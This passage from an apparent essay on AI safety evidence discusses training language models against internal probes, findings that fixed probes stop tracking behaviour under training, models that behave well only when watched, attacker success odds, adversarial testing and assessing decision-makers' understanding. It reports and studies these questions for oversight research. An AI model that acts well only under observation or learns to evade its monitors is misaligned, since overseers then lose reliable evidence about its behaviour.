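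Nanda is more open to training language models on internal measurements. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training uses some proxy for good behaviour, and sees no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on a model's outputs but forbid those based on its internals. Internal measurements might help developers teach good behaviour that is hard to judge from outside, for example when a model may be behaving well only because it knows someone is watching. A critic replied that developers can still look inside a model if training on its outputs merely hides bad behaviour, but they may have nowhere further to look if training on its internals hides it.

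*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that when a model was trained against a fixed internal measurement, the measurement soon stopped reflecting the model's behaviour, but that training against measurements researchers kept updating improved the behaviour and left it detectable. A complete ban on training against internal measurements therefore looks too strict. But developers who have trained a model to do well on a measurement shouldn't present it as independent evidence that the model is safe.

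### What a claim of trustworthiness needs besides interpretability

The 1998 forecast about PageRank lacked a precise attacker model. A developer who calls a language model trustworthy needs one, and it should include the number of attempts an attacker gets. If each hostile prompt has an independent one in 10,000 chance of working, someone who sends 1,000 prompts has a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one success, and someone who sends a million is almost certain to succeed.

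Behavioural tests can then check the claim. Barez and colleagues recommend testing against attackers who know all the safeguards, much as cryptographers assume that an enemy knows the cipher. They also want researchers to state how much of a model was examined. A search of the most influential tenth of a model's connections, for example, cannot show that no deception circuit exists.

Developers also have to keep monitoring a model after release. People will use it in ways the tests didn't cover, and if its weights change, the earlier test results describe a model that is no longer running. Barez and colleagues advise developers to check their interpretability tools regularly on live data, combine them with other safeguards, and have a cautious fallback in case they fail.

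Someone also has to weigh this evidence and decide whether to release the model. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that AI-written safety documents may look convincing although nobody understands them. They propose that decision-makers show that they understand the safety argument, the system in its surroundings, the decision and the reasons for framing it as they did. Decision-makers would have to explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. By this standard, Page and his colleagues understood their equation but not its surroundings. Barrett and colleagues applied the method to a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They designed tests of the decision-maker's understanding but have not yet tried them on anyone.
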